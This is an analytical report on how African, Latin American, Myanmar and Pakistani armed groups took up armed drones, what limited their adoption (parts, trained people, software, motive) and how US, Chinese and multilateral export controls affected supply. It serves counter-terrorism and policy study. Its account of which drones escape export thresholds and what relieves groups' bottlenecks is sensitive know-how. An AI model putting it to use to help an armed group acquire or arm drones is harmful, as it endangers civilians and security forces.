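Jihadist groups in Africa began using drones in about 2020, to film propaganda and guide ground attacks. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, began bombing with them in September 2023 and had carried out at least 17 armed drone attacks by October 2025, according to *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025). JNIM is the only armed group on the continent that has attacked with drones in three countries: Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo.

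Those 17 attacks are far fewer than the 100 or more cases of drone violence that The Guardian reported for JNIM five months later. ADF Magazine's figures add up to about 80 attacks across all of Africa in 2024 and 2025, well short of 100 even if JNIM had carried out every one. The Guardian's figure therefore probably includes flights that filmed or guided a ground assault, as ACLED's count of 16 incidents for ISWAP does. By Dass's count, JNIM averaged just under one strike a month, which would not meet a definition of routine use that requires monthly attacks.

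The Azawad Liberation Front, which wants independence for northern Mali, started using drones later, but its technology advanced faster. Dass counts at least 12 armed drone attacks by the Front on Malian and Russian forces between July 2024 and October 2025. The Front has FPV drones and, more recently, fibre-optic ones. It also used drones in operations that brought down Malian army helicopters in July 2024 and February 2025.

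The Front may also have had help from a state. Ukrainian military intelligence allegedly gave it and another Malian group drones and training, and Dass thinks the Front's fibre-optic drones support the allegation. They are weak evidence on their own, since Hezbollah also has such drones and NCITE found the Jalisco cartel experimenting with them.

Islamic State's Sahel branch used drones to guide an assault on a Malian base in August 2022. According to Dass, it began using armed drones in May 2025, when it attacked military positions at Eknewan in Niger and killed 64 soldiers. Serwat, writing about the January 2026 attack on Niamey airport, suggested that if an armed drone was used there, it would have been the branch's first in Niger, so the two analysts evidently disagree about what happened at Eknewan.

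The dates in all four cases are easier to compare side by side:

| Groups | First reported scouting or filming | First reported armed use | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican cartels | 2016 at the latest | 2020 at the latest | 221 incidents, 2021–2025 |
| Colombian groups | 2018 | 2019 | 1, 38 and 149 in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (ACLED); 0, 61 and 333 (ministry) |
| Myanmar's resistance | 2021 | December 2021 | over 2,100 events by mid-2025 |
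| JNIM | before September 2023 | September 2023 | at least 17 by October 2025 |
| Azawad Liberation Front | no clear date | July 2024 | at least 12 by October 2025 |

### Videos and manuals

All of these groups could watch the same online videos. Mexico's defence secretary said in 2023 that all the cartels' improvised explosives were "based on tutorials that can be found on the internet". His remark covered roadside bombs as well as drone bombs, and he offered no evidence. The evidence is stronger in Myanmar, where Arnold describes fighters using online videos and downloaded manuals for training and designs. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) also lists open-source knowledge among the reasons drones spread so fast there.

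Online material cannot explain why the groups adopted drones at such different speeds, because nearly all of them had access to it. Colombian groups armed a drone in 2019, but attacks took another five years to become common. Myanmar's new groups went from a first flight to dozens of strikes a month in far less time. A video can save a beginner much trial and error, but the decision to start depends on having a use for drones, some money and people with relevant experience, such as Myanmar's farm-drone users and Colombia's bomb-makers. Internet access may account for some of the difference in Africa, where Dass suggests that satellite internet has brought online instructions to fighters in remote areas.

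Armed groups also learn from video that drones are worth having. Most attack footage teaches little about building or flying a drone, but it shows that people with similar budgets have succeeded, and a group can learn this even from enemies and strangers. Suat Cubukcu, an NCITE researcher, told the webinar that the war in Ukraine and drone use by other terrorist organisations had served as case studies for the cartels.

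Armed groups may also get more direct teaching online. Víctor Ruiz, who runs a Mexican cybersecurity firm, told Diálogo Américas that manuals in Spanish and Russian circulate on digital black markets, along with live tutorials by former Ukrainian drone operators. Nobody else quoted in the article confirms this.

### Instructors, veterans and defectors

Chávez and Swed found that ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor of drone adoption, and in West Africa the help can sometimes be traced to a particular person or visit. According to a UN report, 13 Islamic State instructors from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad area towards the end of 2024 to help acquire, assemble and use drones. ISWAP carried out its first armed drone attack that December. The group was already experimenting by then, so the trainers cannot have given it the idea, but they may have helped it do in weeks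 what it had failed to do in a year or more.

JNIM reportedly gained a drone expert when Colonel Hussein Ghulam, whom Dass links to the Azawad rebels' drone operations, defected to it in mid-2024. JNIM's drone activity increased afterwards, and Dass thinks Ghulam probably contributed. The timing fits, but JNIM had already been bombing with drones for most of a year, and groups that have just learned a technique tend to use it more in their second year regardless of who joins.

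Al-Shabaab is the best counterexample. It flew drones to film and coordinate an attack on a US base in Kenya in January 2020. It has since recruited engineers, and according to the UN it sent several hundred fighters to Yemen to train with al-Qaeda's branch there. Yet Dass had found no armed drone attack by the group as of October 2025. Al-Shabaab has teachers, territory and money, but it may see little need for armed drones because its truck bombs and ground assaults serve it well enough.

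ACLED describes resistance groups in Myanmar that specialise in teaching, serving as knowledge hubs that provide other units with training and materials. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo also point to decentralised networks for sharing knowledge. This is safer than relying on one expert, because no single arrest or air strike can remove everyone who knows how the drones work.

### Did cartel members train in Ukraine?

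The most widely repeated story about veterans is that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion, the unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. In July 2025 the newsletter *Intelligence Online* and then *Defense News* reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating this possibility. By October there were reports that a Mexican cartel had sent one of its members to the legion for that purpose, according to *Crime by Drone* (2025), a study by GI-TOC, a Geneva-based research network on organised crime.

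The first reports described an investigation into alleged infiltration, but later accounts made a firmer claim. According to Diálogo Américas, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote in September 2025 that members of the Jalisco cartel had gained FPV training in the legion and strengthened the cartel's drone unit. An analyst at a private intelligence firm, quoted in the same Diálogo Américas article, says only that Mexican and Colombian groups were "trying to infiltrate" the Ukrainian army. It is quite likely that some cartel members went, but none of these accounts gives a number of trained pilots or identifies an attack that one of them carried out.

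Cartel drone use in Mexico was growing before the legion existed, so the legion cannot have caused the early rise. Ukraine formed the legion after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, but the Mexican army had already found 107 drone bombs in 2021. In November 2021, *Mexican Cartels Are Embracing Aerial Drones and They're Spreading* (Bunker and Sullivan, 2021) described cartel commandos attacking rivals and security forces with armed drones. Kempkey and colleagues note that the growth predates the reporting, but this is weaker evidence because a cartel member could have trained in 2022 without anyone reporting it until 2025.

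The legion could have contributed to later developments such as the FPV drones and fibre-optic control that NCITE attributes to the Jalisco cartel, but it is not the only possible source. Hezbollah's FPV pilots seem to have largely taught themselves, and some cartel vehicles now have protective cages like those on tanks in Ukraine, which anyone could copy from a news photograph.

### Copying the enemy

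Armed groups learn from those who attack them. At least 31 African states have acquired drones, and Ibrahim Yahaya Ibrahim of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, thinks the effect of these drones on armed groups in Mali and elsewhere may have led the groups to use drones themselves. ISWAP and al-Shabaab have also captured drones from government forces. In Colombia, the air force had been flying surveillance drones for 13 years when the first reports of armed groups' drones came from Tumaco.

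Rivalry between non-state groups has a similar effect. In north-eastern Colombia the ELN guerrillas and a FARC splinter group have used drones against each other, and in Michoacán the Jalisco cartel has been fighting a coalition of local gangs for years. A group attacked with drones learns what they can do and has a strong reason to get its own. This may partly explain why drone use spread so quickly through Colombia's municipalities once a few units had started, although the end of the ceasefire would have had much the same effect.

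The copying goes in both directions. Myanmar's military had flown drones since 2014, made its first recorded drone strike in 2020 and used drones to watch the protests of 2021, so many future resistance fighters had seen one used against them. The resistance then overtook it. When the military expanded its drone programme in 2024, some of its units modified commercial drones and improvised bombs for them, much as resistance groups did. In October 2024 it attacked an ethnic army's headquarters with a drone like those the resistance had long been building. Resistance fighters told ACLED that the military was copying them. ACLED thinks it possible that both sides got their plans from the same outside sources, probably including China, in which case the similarity of the drones is weak evidence of who learned from whom.

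## Finding what holds a group back: components, skills or software

Armed groups in most countries could buy the same quadcopters and watch the same videos. Yet Myanmar's new resistance forces were attacking with drones within a year of forming, while Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) carried out its first drone attack eleven years after accessible drones arrived. Anyone who wants to forecast or slow the spread of a weapon has to know what the slower groups lacked.

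### How to recognise the scarce input

To use drones as weapons, a group needs the aircraft and parts, people who can fly and arm them, and software that makes flying manageable. Because it needs all three, the scarcest one limits how fast it can adopt drones. A group with fifty drones and two pilots would gain much more from a third pilot than from another drone.

Analysts can rarely inspect a group's stores, but they can watch how its drone use responds when one input changes and the others stay roughly the same.

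| What is scarce | When drone use should change | What can produce the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Components | It falls when prices rise or supply stops, and recovers when supply returns | A group that is losing the war also buys fewer drones |
| Skills | It rises soon after trained people arrive, without a new product or a lower price | Experts tend to join groups that have already invested in drones |
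| Software | It jumps in many unconnected groups when an easier product appears | Easier products are often cheaper too |
| Nothing, because the group sees little need | It follows offensives, ceasefires and rivalries | An offensive may also bring in money and recruits |

An armed group's lack of interest in a new weapon is easy to mistake for a lack of means, and this problem underlies the main scholarly dispute about how such groups adopt new weapons.

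### Money and organisational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain how new ways of fighting spread between armies. In this theory, adoption depends on how much money an innovation takes and how far an organisation must change its recruitment, training and command to use it. A rich army may still fail to adopt an innovation if it is too rigid to reorganise.

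*Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) applied the theory to suicide bombing, which is cheap but forces a group to change whom it recruits and how it trains them. Long-established groups struggled with it. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatists of ETA all predated the method, and none adopted it quickly. Very young religiously motivated groups were likely to adopt it, but the likelihood fell sharply with age. Contacts with other groups also mattered. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but it still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998.

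Small drones are also cheap, and scouting with one barely changes how a group works, so under the theory they should spread quickly and widely. The surge after 2013 fits that expectation, as does the number of groups that learned from allies. ISWAP's long delay is harder to explain, since a quadcopter cost a few hundred dollars for most of that time.

The prediction that older groups adopt more slowly is difficult to test with drones. Myanmar's new groups began arming drones far sooner than its old ethnic armies did, but some of the old armies were observing ceasefires. Hezbollah, which dates from the 1980s, has become one of the heaviest users. Horowitz also notes that experienced groups are often better at innovations that improve on what they already do, as a drone that corrects mortar fire does. Either result therefore fits the theory unless the analyst decides beforehand how disruptive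 drones are.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, doubted that the theory explained suicide bombing at all. Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, argued that groups adopted the method because they faced technologically superior enemies. After Horowitz defended his findings, Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, criticized his data on 233 terrorist groups. He had measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had disbanded long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old, and one that existed only in 2005 as one year old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the method was famous, so they may have adopted it because they had seen others use it, not because they were young.

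The Gillis' most useful objection is that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in the new tactic, so he counted every group that did not adopt it as unable to. When they added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, the key variable in Horowitz's theory lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz answered that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, which makes tanks an odd measure. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it does not answer the objection about motive. The most informative groups are those that tried to get drones working and failed, because they clearly wanted to use them.

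### Industry and infrastructure

Gilli and Gilli (2016) argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* that a lack of capacity held back the spread of drones. They said that developing advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a newcomer cannot borrow from other fields, and that using them also takes organisation and infrastructure. They examined surveillance drones, combat drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt these weapons.

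*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) likens counting a country's drones without considering its infrastructure to counting its trains without looking at the length of its railways. France funded a series of drone programmes from the late 1990s but gave up in 2013 and bought an American model. Countries without communications satellites could not fly drones much beyond 100 km. Mortars and car bombs served non-state groups far more cheaply than drones.

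Within a year, Islamic State was bombing Iraqi soldiers from quadcopters many times a month. It did not need its own aircraft industry because consumer firms had already developed the drones. FPV drones have since given armed groups a crude loitering munition for a few hundred dollars. The industrial barrier the Gillis described turned out to be low for small drones.

The barrier has weakened much less for long-range weapons, as shown by the gap in range between the Houthis and groups without a long-term sponsor. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found a similar divide among states in *Droning On*. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but technological capacity strongly predicted which would get the most sophisticated ones.

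The Gillis were also mainly asking whether drones would change the balance of power between states, and they accepted that poor countries and armed groups would use them. The spread of quadcopters does not refute that argument, which they maintained in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022). Their passing remark about mortars and car bombs has held up less well, though it was true for some groups for years.

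### What predicted adoption among 998 groups

Chávez and Swed tested these ideas on drones with their dataset of 998 groups. They wanted to check a common view that nearly all the groups using drones were jihadist groups in the Middle East with territory and Iranian backing.

Chávez and Swed found that links to other armed groups were the strongest predictor of drone adoption, ahead of Iranian sponsorship, intensive attacks and drug dealing. But adoption was rare, so even a strong predictor could leave most groups without drones. If 65 of the 998 groups had drones, and a factor tripled a group's chance of having them, about four in five groups with that factor would still have had none. Most well-connected groups may therefore have had no drones in 2019.

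The result also does not show which input was scarce, because an ally can provide any of them. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen began using drones in mid-2023 and got them with Houthi help. ISWAP's allies sent it instructors. Links between groups can relieve a shortage of parts or skills, or just show a sceptical commander that drones work. They count against the idea that software was the only obstacle, since groups can buy an easy-to-use product whether or not they have allies.

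A more basic weakness is that a sample ending in 2019 cannot separate groups that will never adopt drones from groups that had not yet done so. Several apparent non-adopters in 2019 were bombing with drones five years later. The data also predate Myanmar's new resistance forces, the cartels' bombing campaigns and the spread of FPV drones from Ukraine. A model fitted to the earlier period would probably predict the later one less well, because people who know how to arm a drone are now much easier to find.

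Some groups may also be in the wrong category. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) counted 40 groups with drones, compared with 65 in the later count. If the two counts cover much the same years, as their dates suggest, the first missed about 25 adopters. Other groups may have used drones without anyone reporting it. These are likely to be obscure groups with few known allies, so missing them would make alliances look more important than they are. Chávez and Swed have since compiled a new dataset on innovation by armed groups, dated 2026 on Swed's project page, which could show whether their ranking still holds.

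### When components are scarce

Armed groups can now usually get basic drones. In Pakistan, militants pay between $200 and $1,000 for a quadcopter. The U.S. Air Force study *Miniature Menace* cites Boko Haram, the Nigerian group from which ISWAP split, as one that never built the network it needed to import drones. But Chávez and Swed reported in 2020 that Boko Haram had begun using drones to scout. A poor supply network seems to have delayed the group without stopping it.

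Cost may keep groups from acquiring larger drones. Before they returned to power in 2021, the Afghan Taliban had a secret unit of 12 engineers and technicians who armed small commercial drones. It carried out six or seven attacks in 2020 and 2021, mostly against local commanders and checkpoints. The drones were noisy and carried little, and the one large industrial drone the unit smuggled from China cost $60,000. Basit and Dass (2024), in *Tech and Terror*, say that the cost forced the Taliban to abandon the unit. But the Taliban also won the war in 2021 and no longer needed the unit, so cost may not fully explain why they abandoned it.

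The best test would be a sudden cut in supply while a group still had trained pilots and was still fighting. Something similar happened in Myanmar in late 2024, when supplies tightened and resistance strikes became less frequent, but the army was also jamming more drones, which may have contributed to the decline.

### When an easier product arrives

Before about 2013, flying a drone well enough to use it in war took considerable skill. Rezwan Ferdaus, an American whom the FBI caught in a sting, had planned to fly three aircraft carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol. He would have needed a long runway, and his aircraft were unstable and could carry little. Later consumer drones could take off and land automatically, stabilise themselves and follow a preset route, so software did much of what had previously required a trained pilot.

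In 2011, after NATO declined to share aerial surveillance with Libyan rebels, they bought a small Canadian drone, which a veteran brought to them from Malta by tuna boat. They used it to find enemy positions on the march to Tripoli. A person with a stake in the manufacturer said the rebels had needed "barely a day of training". That may understate the training required, but they clearly learned fast.

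Chávez and Swed date the surge from about 2013, as we would expect if a lack of software had been holding groups back. Falling prices probably contributed too, and their effect is hard to separate from that of software because the same products were both cheaper and easier to use.

But difficulty in flying cannot have held back the groups that waited another ten years, since easy-to-fly drones were on sale the whole time. More experienced groups such as Hezbollah and the Azawad Liberation Front have even taken up FPV drones, which are harder to fly. They probably would not have done so if flying were still their main obstacle.

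### When trained people arrive

African groups had drones for years before they could attack with them. In a 2024 UNIDIR study, Morais Figueiredo found that 43% of incidents between January 2018 and June 2023 involved scouting and 6% involved direct strikes. She judged that no group had yet used armed drones in strike operations, so the 6% were presumably trials or unconfirmed reports. The groups used drones when the opportunity arose, and none had a well-resourced programme.

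Many of these groups were expert makers of roadside bombs, and they had both aircraft and explosives, but they seem to have lacked someone who had already combined the two. ISWAP's record fits this explanation best. Its earlier experiments show that it wanted armed drones, its first attack came soon after the Islamic State instructors arrived, and no new product appeared then that would explain the change.

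Dass considers knowledge transfer the most important outside influence on whether groups adopt drones. But nearly all his examples are groups that succeeded, so they mostly leave out those that received training and failed. The comparison should include Al-Shabaab, which had training but did not go on to bomb from drones.

Written instructions seem to matter less than teachers. Islamic State's Khorasan branch, which operates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, has issued five manuals on drones and how to arm them but has not armed any itself, according to *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones' Diffusion into Pakistan's Threat Landscape*, a 2026 study by Basit of RSIS, a security school in Singapore. Basit attributes this to a hostile environment and the lack of a safe place to practise. AI coding tools may eventually reduce the number of engineers a group needs, but they would not solve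 those problems.

### The Pakistani Taliban: late, then fast

Pakistan's armed groups are the most useful late adopters to study, because researchers wrote down why they had no drone campaign just before they started one. In April 2024 Basit and Dass cited a count of 31 drone attacks in South Asia between 2006 and 2023, compared with 1,025 in the Middle East and North Africa. They gave several reasons why the Pakistani Taliban and Islamic State's Khorasan branch had held back:

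- In open and mountainous country, soldiers could shoot drones down more easily than in a city.
- A roadside bomb cost about $350 and did more damage than a commercial drone costing $500 to $1,000, and there was no shortage of suicide bombers.
- Few foreign experts of the kind who had helped Islamic State in Iraq and Syria were in the region.
- The Afghan Taliban, who were hosting the Pakistani group, did not want their guests' experiments to cause them diplomatic trouble.

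Between July and September 2024, drones attacked Pakistani security forces six times in North Waziristan, a district on the Afghan border. *TTP's Technological Advancement and Pakistan's Counterterrorism Challenges* (Sulaiman, 2026) reports that the military faced about 405 drone attacks by the Pakistani Taliban and its affiliates in 2025. Sulaiman says the Pakistani Taliban began the drone attacks, while Basit says a rival alliance, Ittehad-ul-Mujahideen Pakistan, did.

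The mountainous terrain did not change between 2023 and 2025, so it cannot have been the decisive obstacle. Software cannot have been either, because quadcopters had been easy to fly for a decade. Drone prices fell, but mainly for cheaper models, and a roadside bomb still cost about as much as a cheap drone.

According to Basit's later study, al-Qaeda trained Pakistani groups in Afghanistan to adapt quadcopters for scouting and attack, and the Afghan Taliban gave them a refuge in which to learn. The separatist Baloch Liberation Army, which has no ideological sympathy with the Pakistani Taliban, then learned from them, according to UN monitors whom Basit cites. This makes skills the most likely bottleneck, but Basit gives no dates for al-Qaeda's training, so it is impossible to check whether drone use rose soon after it began. *Nascent Adoption* (Dass and Basit, 2025) also lists lack of expertise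 among the reasons for the delay, along with cost and the availability of more lethal weapons. Basit wrote or co-wrote both studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be from separate researchers.

The delay was also somewhat shorter than it appeared. The Pakistani Taliban carried out drone attacks without claiming them until after the rival alliance began claiming its own in mid-2025. It feared that the attacks would provoke Pakistan into pressuring the group's Afghan hosts, and that civilian deaths would damage its image as a defender of Pashtuns. Counting only claimed attacks would therefore date its adoption about a year too late.

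### Groups that do not need drones

Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, argues that whether a group uses drones depends on the setting of its conflict, its aims and its capacity to adopt the technology. Of these, only capacity is a bottleneck in the ordinary sense, and a shortage of parts or pilots holds back only groups that want drones.

The Afghan Taliban's decisions about drones have changed with their circumstances. They built a drone unit as insurgents and closed it when they took over the state. Since then, during tensions with Pakistan, the Taliban government has reportedly sent one-way attack drones as far as the Islamabad area. Changes in skill don't explain either the closure or the return to drones, since the Taliban presumably kept their skills in between.

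Other groups want drones for publicity more than for damage. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch adopted them while it was in decline, under a leader who hoped to restore its image. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones a propaganda tool for Africa's armed groups* quotes Chávez on the Houthis, for whom even launching a drone "makes a statement". A few flights and good footage can satisfy a group with that aim, so more parts or training would not necessarily lead it to attack more.

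Beliefs can also hold a group back. Basit (2025) reports in *The Diffusion of Emerging Technologies into Pakistan's Militant Landscape and Its Implications* that Islamic State has been reluctant to embrace AI fully because its members disagree about whether it is useful and whether religion permits it. Dass found little religious debate about drones, perhaps because groups regard them as tools.

### From getting drones to keeping them in the air

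What holds a group back changes as it progresses. At first it needs a drone, which used to require a state sponsor or unusually skilled engineers and now costs a few hundred dollars. To use drones every week, it then needs more pilots, a workshop, replacements for crashed aircraft and somewhere safe to train. Islamic State managed this with central production and standard forms, but most African groups had not done so by 2023.

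A group that attacks often enough provokes countermeasures. Patro (2026) reports in *Drones as a Force Multiplier in Pakistani Taliban Operations* that drone attacks declined in areas of Pakistan where militants knew the police had counter-drone and night-vision equipment, though some attacks may have moved elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, police in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the province bordering Afghanistan, reportedly foiled 341 drone attacks, while more than 100 others went ahead and killed at least 29 members of the security forces. If those figures do not overlap, about three in four attempts failed.

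This makes it harder to accept Basit's judgement that the Pakistani Taliban is between the breakthrough and competition stages of the four-stage model, since a breakthrough is supposed to mean that success has become much more common. Police have reasons to exaggerate the number of attacks they stop, but even if the true number were half what they report, failures would still outnumber successes. The group may have begun competing with Pakistan's defences before it had mastered drones.

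Jamming could hold back many late adopters. Islamic State flew small drones over Mosul for months while its opponents had little equipment to counter them, but a group starting now may meet jammers within its first year. More aircraft would help such a group little, because few would get through. Software that completes the last part of a flight without a radio link would help more, provided the group already has pilots and technicians who can keep ordinary drones working.

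## Measuring what export controls have done

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. Governments have applied them to missiles and large drones for decades. China, home to the company with more than two-thirds of the world drone market, has changed its own controls several times since 2023. The best evidence that a control can hurt an armed group comes from Myanmar, where the price of a farm drone roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025 and the resistance flew fewer drone attacks. But the resistance also faced jammers, a falling currency and Chinese pressure to stop fighting, so only part of the change can be due to the control.

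### What a control can change

An effective export control should affect what buyers pay, how long they wait, the quality they get and the number of drones they fly. It can have some of these effects without the others. If a quadcopter doubles in price, a poor group buys half as many, while a rich one may buy as many as before. Delay matters most to a group that loses drones every week and hardly at all to a cell planning one attack.

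Price and quantity together help distinguish a cut in supply from a fall in demand. If supply shrinks, use falls and the price rises, whereas if a group wants fewer drones, perhaps because of a ceasefire, the price should fall along with use. Jamming complicates this because it makes each drone less useful but also destroys drones that the group must replace, so it could move the price either way.

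Comparing the months before and after an export control is not enough to measure its effect, because a war changes much else over the same period. It also helps to look at untargeted buyers in the same country, at the same drone across a different border, and at other imports, which are subject to the same inflation and exchange rate but not the control. For Myanmar, published figures allow only the comparison between buyers.

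### The international rules

The United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its members agree to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and to review case by case those that fly as far with a smaller load. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, these limits were based on nuclear weapons, since 500 kg was the estimated minimum weight of a simple warhead and 300 km the shortest distance for a strategic strike. Camera drones and FPV drones fall far short of the limits, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that the regime does not cover drones below them.

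The Missile Technology Control Regime is voluntary and has no penalties, and no member can veto another's sale. The Arms Control Association credits it with slowing or stopping several missile programmes, including one shared by Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. The governments in those cases were trying to buy equipment that few countries made. Iran is not a member, so the regime did not directly restrict its supply of long-range drones to the Houthis.

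The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, its members decide by consensus and enforce the rules through their own export laws. China belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The MTCR's members rejected China's 2004 application because Chinese firms were still supplying missile technology to countries such as North Korea.

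The American dual-use list covered drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they could also fly steadily in strong wind (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Steptoe says this included most commercial drones. In January 2026 the United States removed the licence requirement for sending most Wassenaar members covered drones that fly for less than an hour, citing "broad foreign availability". It expected the January changes to cut licence applications by 30 a year, which suggests that little of the world's drone trade went through the American system.

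In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) went further, raising the limit to three hours and dropping the wind test, but it kept restrictions on sales for military use. Steptoe notes that drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment remain under stricter rules, so that a buyer cannot get the equipment by buying a cheap drone that carries it.

### China's rules since 2023

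On 1 September 2023, China began a temporary control on drone exports, to last up to two years. It already required licences for its more capable drones. The new control, translated in sUAS News' *China* (2023), covered drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight for 30 minutes or more, weighed over 7 kg at take-off or 4 kg empty, and had at least one listed feature, such as a device for dropping loads. Most camera drones were too light to be covered. China also banned exports of drones outside these controls if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for terrorism or military use.

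A year later, China added infrared imaging equipment, lasers for marking targets and precise navigation instruments to its control list and lifted its temporary restrictions on civilian drones, according to Fortune (2024). Global Times, a state newspaper, reported that China also banned the export of any civilian drone intended for military purposes.

China's latest rules on drone exports took effect on 18 November 2026. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that exporters need permission for drones that can fly for three hours or more. For drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and cope with strong wind, exporters need only a certificate, which they get by filing details before each shipment. The rules also cover autopilots specially designed for drones, and radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten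 aircraft. The autopilot rule could matter more to armed groups than the limits on flight time, since groups that build their own drones buy parts, but it is too new to have had any measurable effect.

| Rule | Main test for a drone | Small drones outside it |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR | range of 300 km or more | camera drones and FPV drones |
| American list until August 2026 | one hour's flight, or 30 minutes with steady flight in strong wind | FPV drones and weaker camera drones |
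| American list since August 2026 | three hours' flight, 300 km range or sensitive equipment | nearly all small commercial drones |
| China's temporary rule, 2023–2024 | 30 minutes' flight, a minimum weight and a listed feature | FPV drones and most camera drones |
| China's rules since November 2026 | three hours' flight, or 30 minutes with steady flight in strong wind | FPV drones and some camera drones |

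Export limits based on flight time go out of date quickly because consumer drones keep improving. A 30-minute limit once separated hobby drones from professional ones, but many consumer drones now exceed it. Governments must either require licenses for ordinary camera drones or raise the limit. Within about three months in 2026, both the United States and China raised their main limit to three hours.

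Most of the drones that armed groups use fall below the listed thresholds, so controlling them depends mainly on the bans on military and terrorist use. UN Security Council resolution 2370 of 2017 likewise calls on states to keep drones and their parts from people involved in terrorism. Such bans work only if the seller or a customs officer can tell who the final user is. A shop that sells one quadcopter for cash, as some of Islamic State's suppliers apparently did, usually can't tell who will use it.

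### What happened in Myanmar

Myanmar is an early test of China's 2023 drone export control, because the resistance's largest drone campaign began eight weeks after the control took effect. DW reports that resistance groups are believed to have dropped some 20,000 bombs from drones during Operation 1027, the offensive of late 2023. In January 2024 they carried out more than 130 drone strike events. The control did not visibly slow them, but they may have been using stocks bought earlier, and most of their drones were probably below its thresholds.

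A year later, in September 2024, a deputy minister of the junta visited China and asked it to block exports of drone parts and other dual-use items to resistance groups, according to ACLED. DW reports that China began to restrict these exports late that year. Inside Myanmar, the junta reportedly ordered the arrest of people who sold or imported these goods.

China also closed border crossings, though its main aim was to get the ethnic armies near its border to stop fighting, not to block drones (Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung 2025, *Too Little, Too Late*). It cut off electricity and internet service along the border and shut down trade. After one of the three armies behind Operation 1027 signed a ceasefire in January 2025, China reopened three main gates but kept three others blocked.

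ACLED found that most drones had doubled in price since 2023. Its one detailed example comes from an expert it interviewed, who said that farm drones used in combat had risen from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250 in 2025. By February 2025 the resistance was carrying out fewer than 40 drone strike events a month, about 70% fewer than in January 2024.

### How much was the supply cut?

The timing is the main reason to doubt that the supply cut caused the fall in resistance strikes. According to DW's account of ACLED's data, strikes fell sharply from early 2024, months before the junta made its request, so the supply cut cannot have started the decline. If the fall from 130 to 40 had been steady, about three-fifths of it would have come by September 2024, but the published figures do not show how steep it was before and after that month. The price rise is measured from 2023, so some of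 it may also predate the request.

Drones became more expensive as the resistance flew fewer attacks, which falling demand alone does not explain. Something must have made them harder or more costly to obtain. Possible causes are China's restrictions, the closed gates, the arrests and the weak currency.

How much the currency matters depends on how the expert calculated the dollar prices. Myanmar's kyat had lost more than 40% of its value by the end of 2024, so an import with an unchanged dollar price would cost about 67% more in kyat. If the expert converted both prices at the market rate of the day, the dollar prices already exclude this effect, and the whole 108% is a real increase. If the expert used the official rate, which has stayed far from the market rate, the currency alone would have raised the price from $3,000 to about $5,000, and other causes would have added only about 25%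 to that. ACLED names the weak kyat as one cause of the rise, which suggests that the conversion did not remove its effect completely. A reasonable estimate of the rise due to other causes is therefore between 25% and 108%.

Inflation of 27% in 2023 and 22% in 2024 does not need to be deducted separately in full, because import prices rise partly as a result of the currency falling. Inflation did raise transport and other local costs. Nobody has published the price of a comparable import that the control did not cover, such as a motorcycle or a water pump, which would show how much of the increase was general.

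Claims of larger price increases need more care. In *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*, Su Mon Thant (2026) said that a drone that once cost $500 to build now costs $6,000, a twelvefold rise, but she also wrote the ACLED study that found a doubling. The $6,000 is close to the price of a farm drone, so her two figures may describe different kinds of aircraft. In July 2025 the head of a resistance drone unit told DW that one-way attack drones could still cost just a few hundred dollars. Su Mon Thant's remark that the groups could no longer buy batteries may be true in some places, but it cannot be true everywhere, because the groups were still flying drones.

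Jamming probably contributed as much to the decline in drone attacks as higher prices did. By 2025 Myanmar's army had jammers at almost all its major bases, with a range of up to a kilometre. One small group in the Sagaing region told ACLED that it went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to them. The two effects multiply. If a drone costs twice as much and jammers stop half of those that fly, each successful attack costs four times as much, and a group with a fixed budget can make only a quarter as many. No one knows the true share of drones lost, but the example shows why it is hard to attribute the whole decline to either cause.

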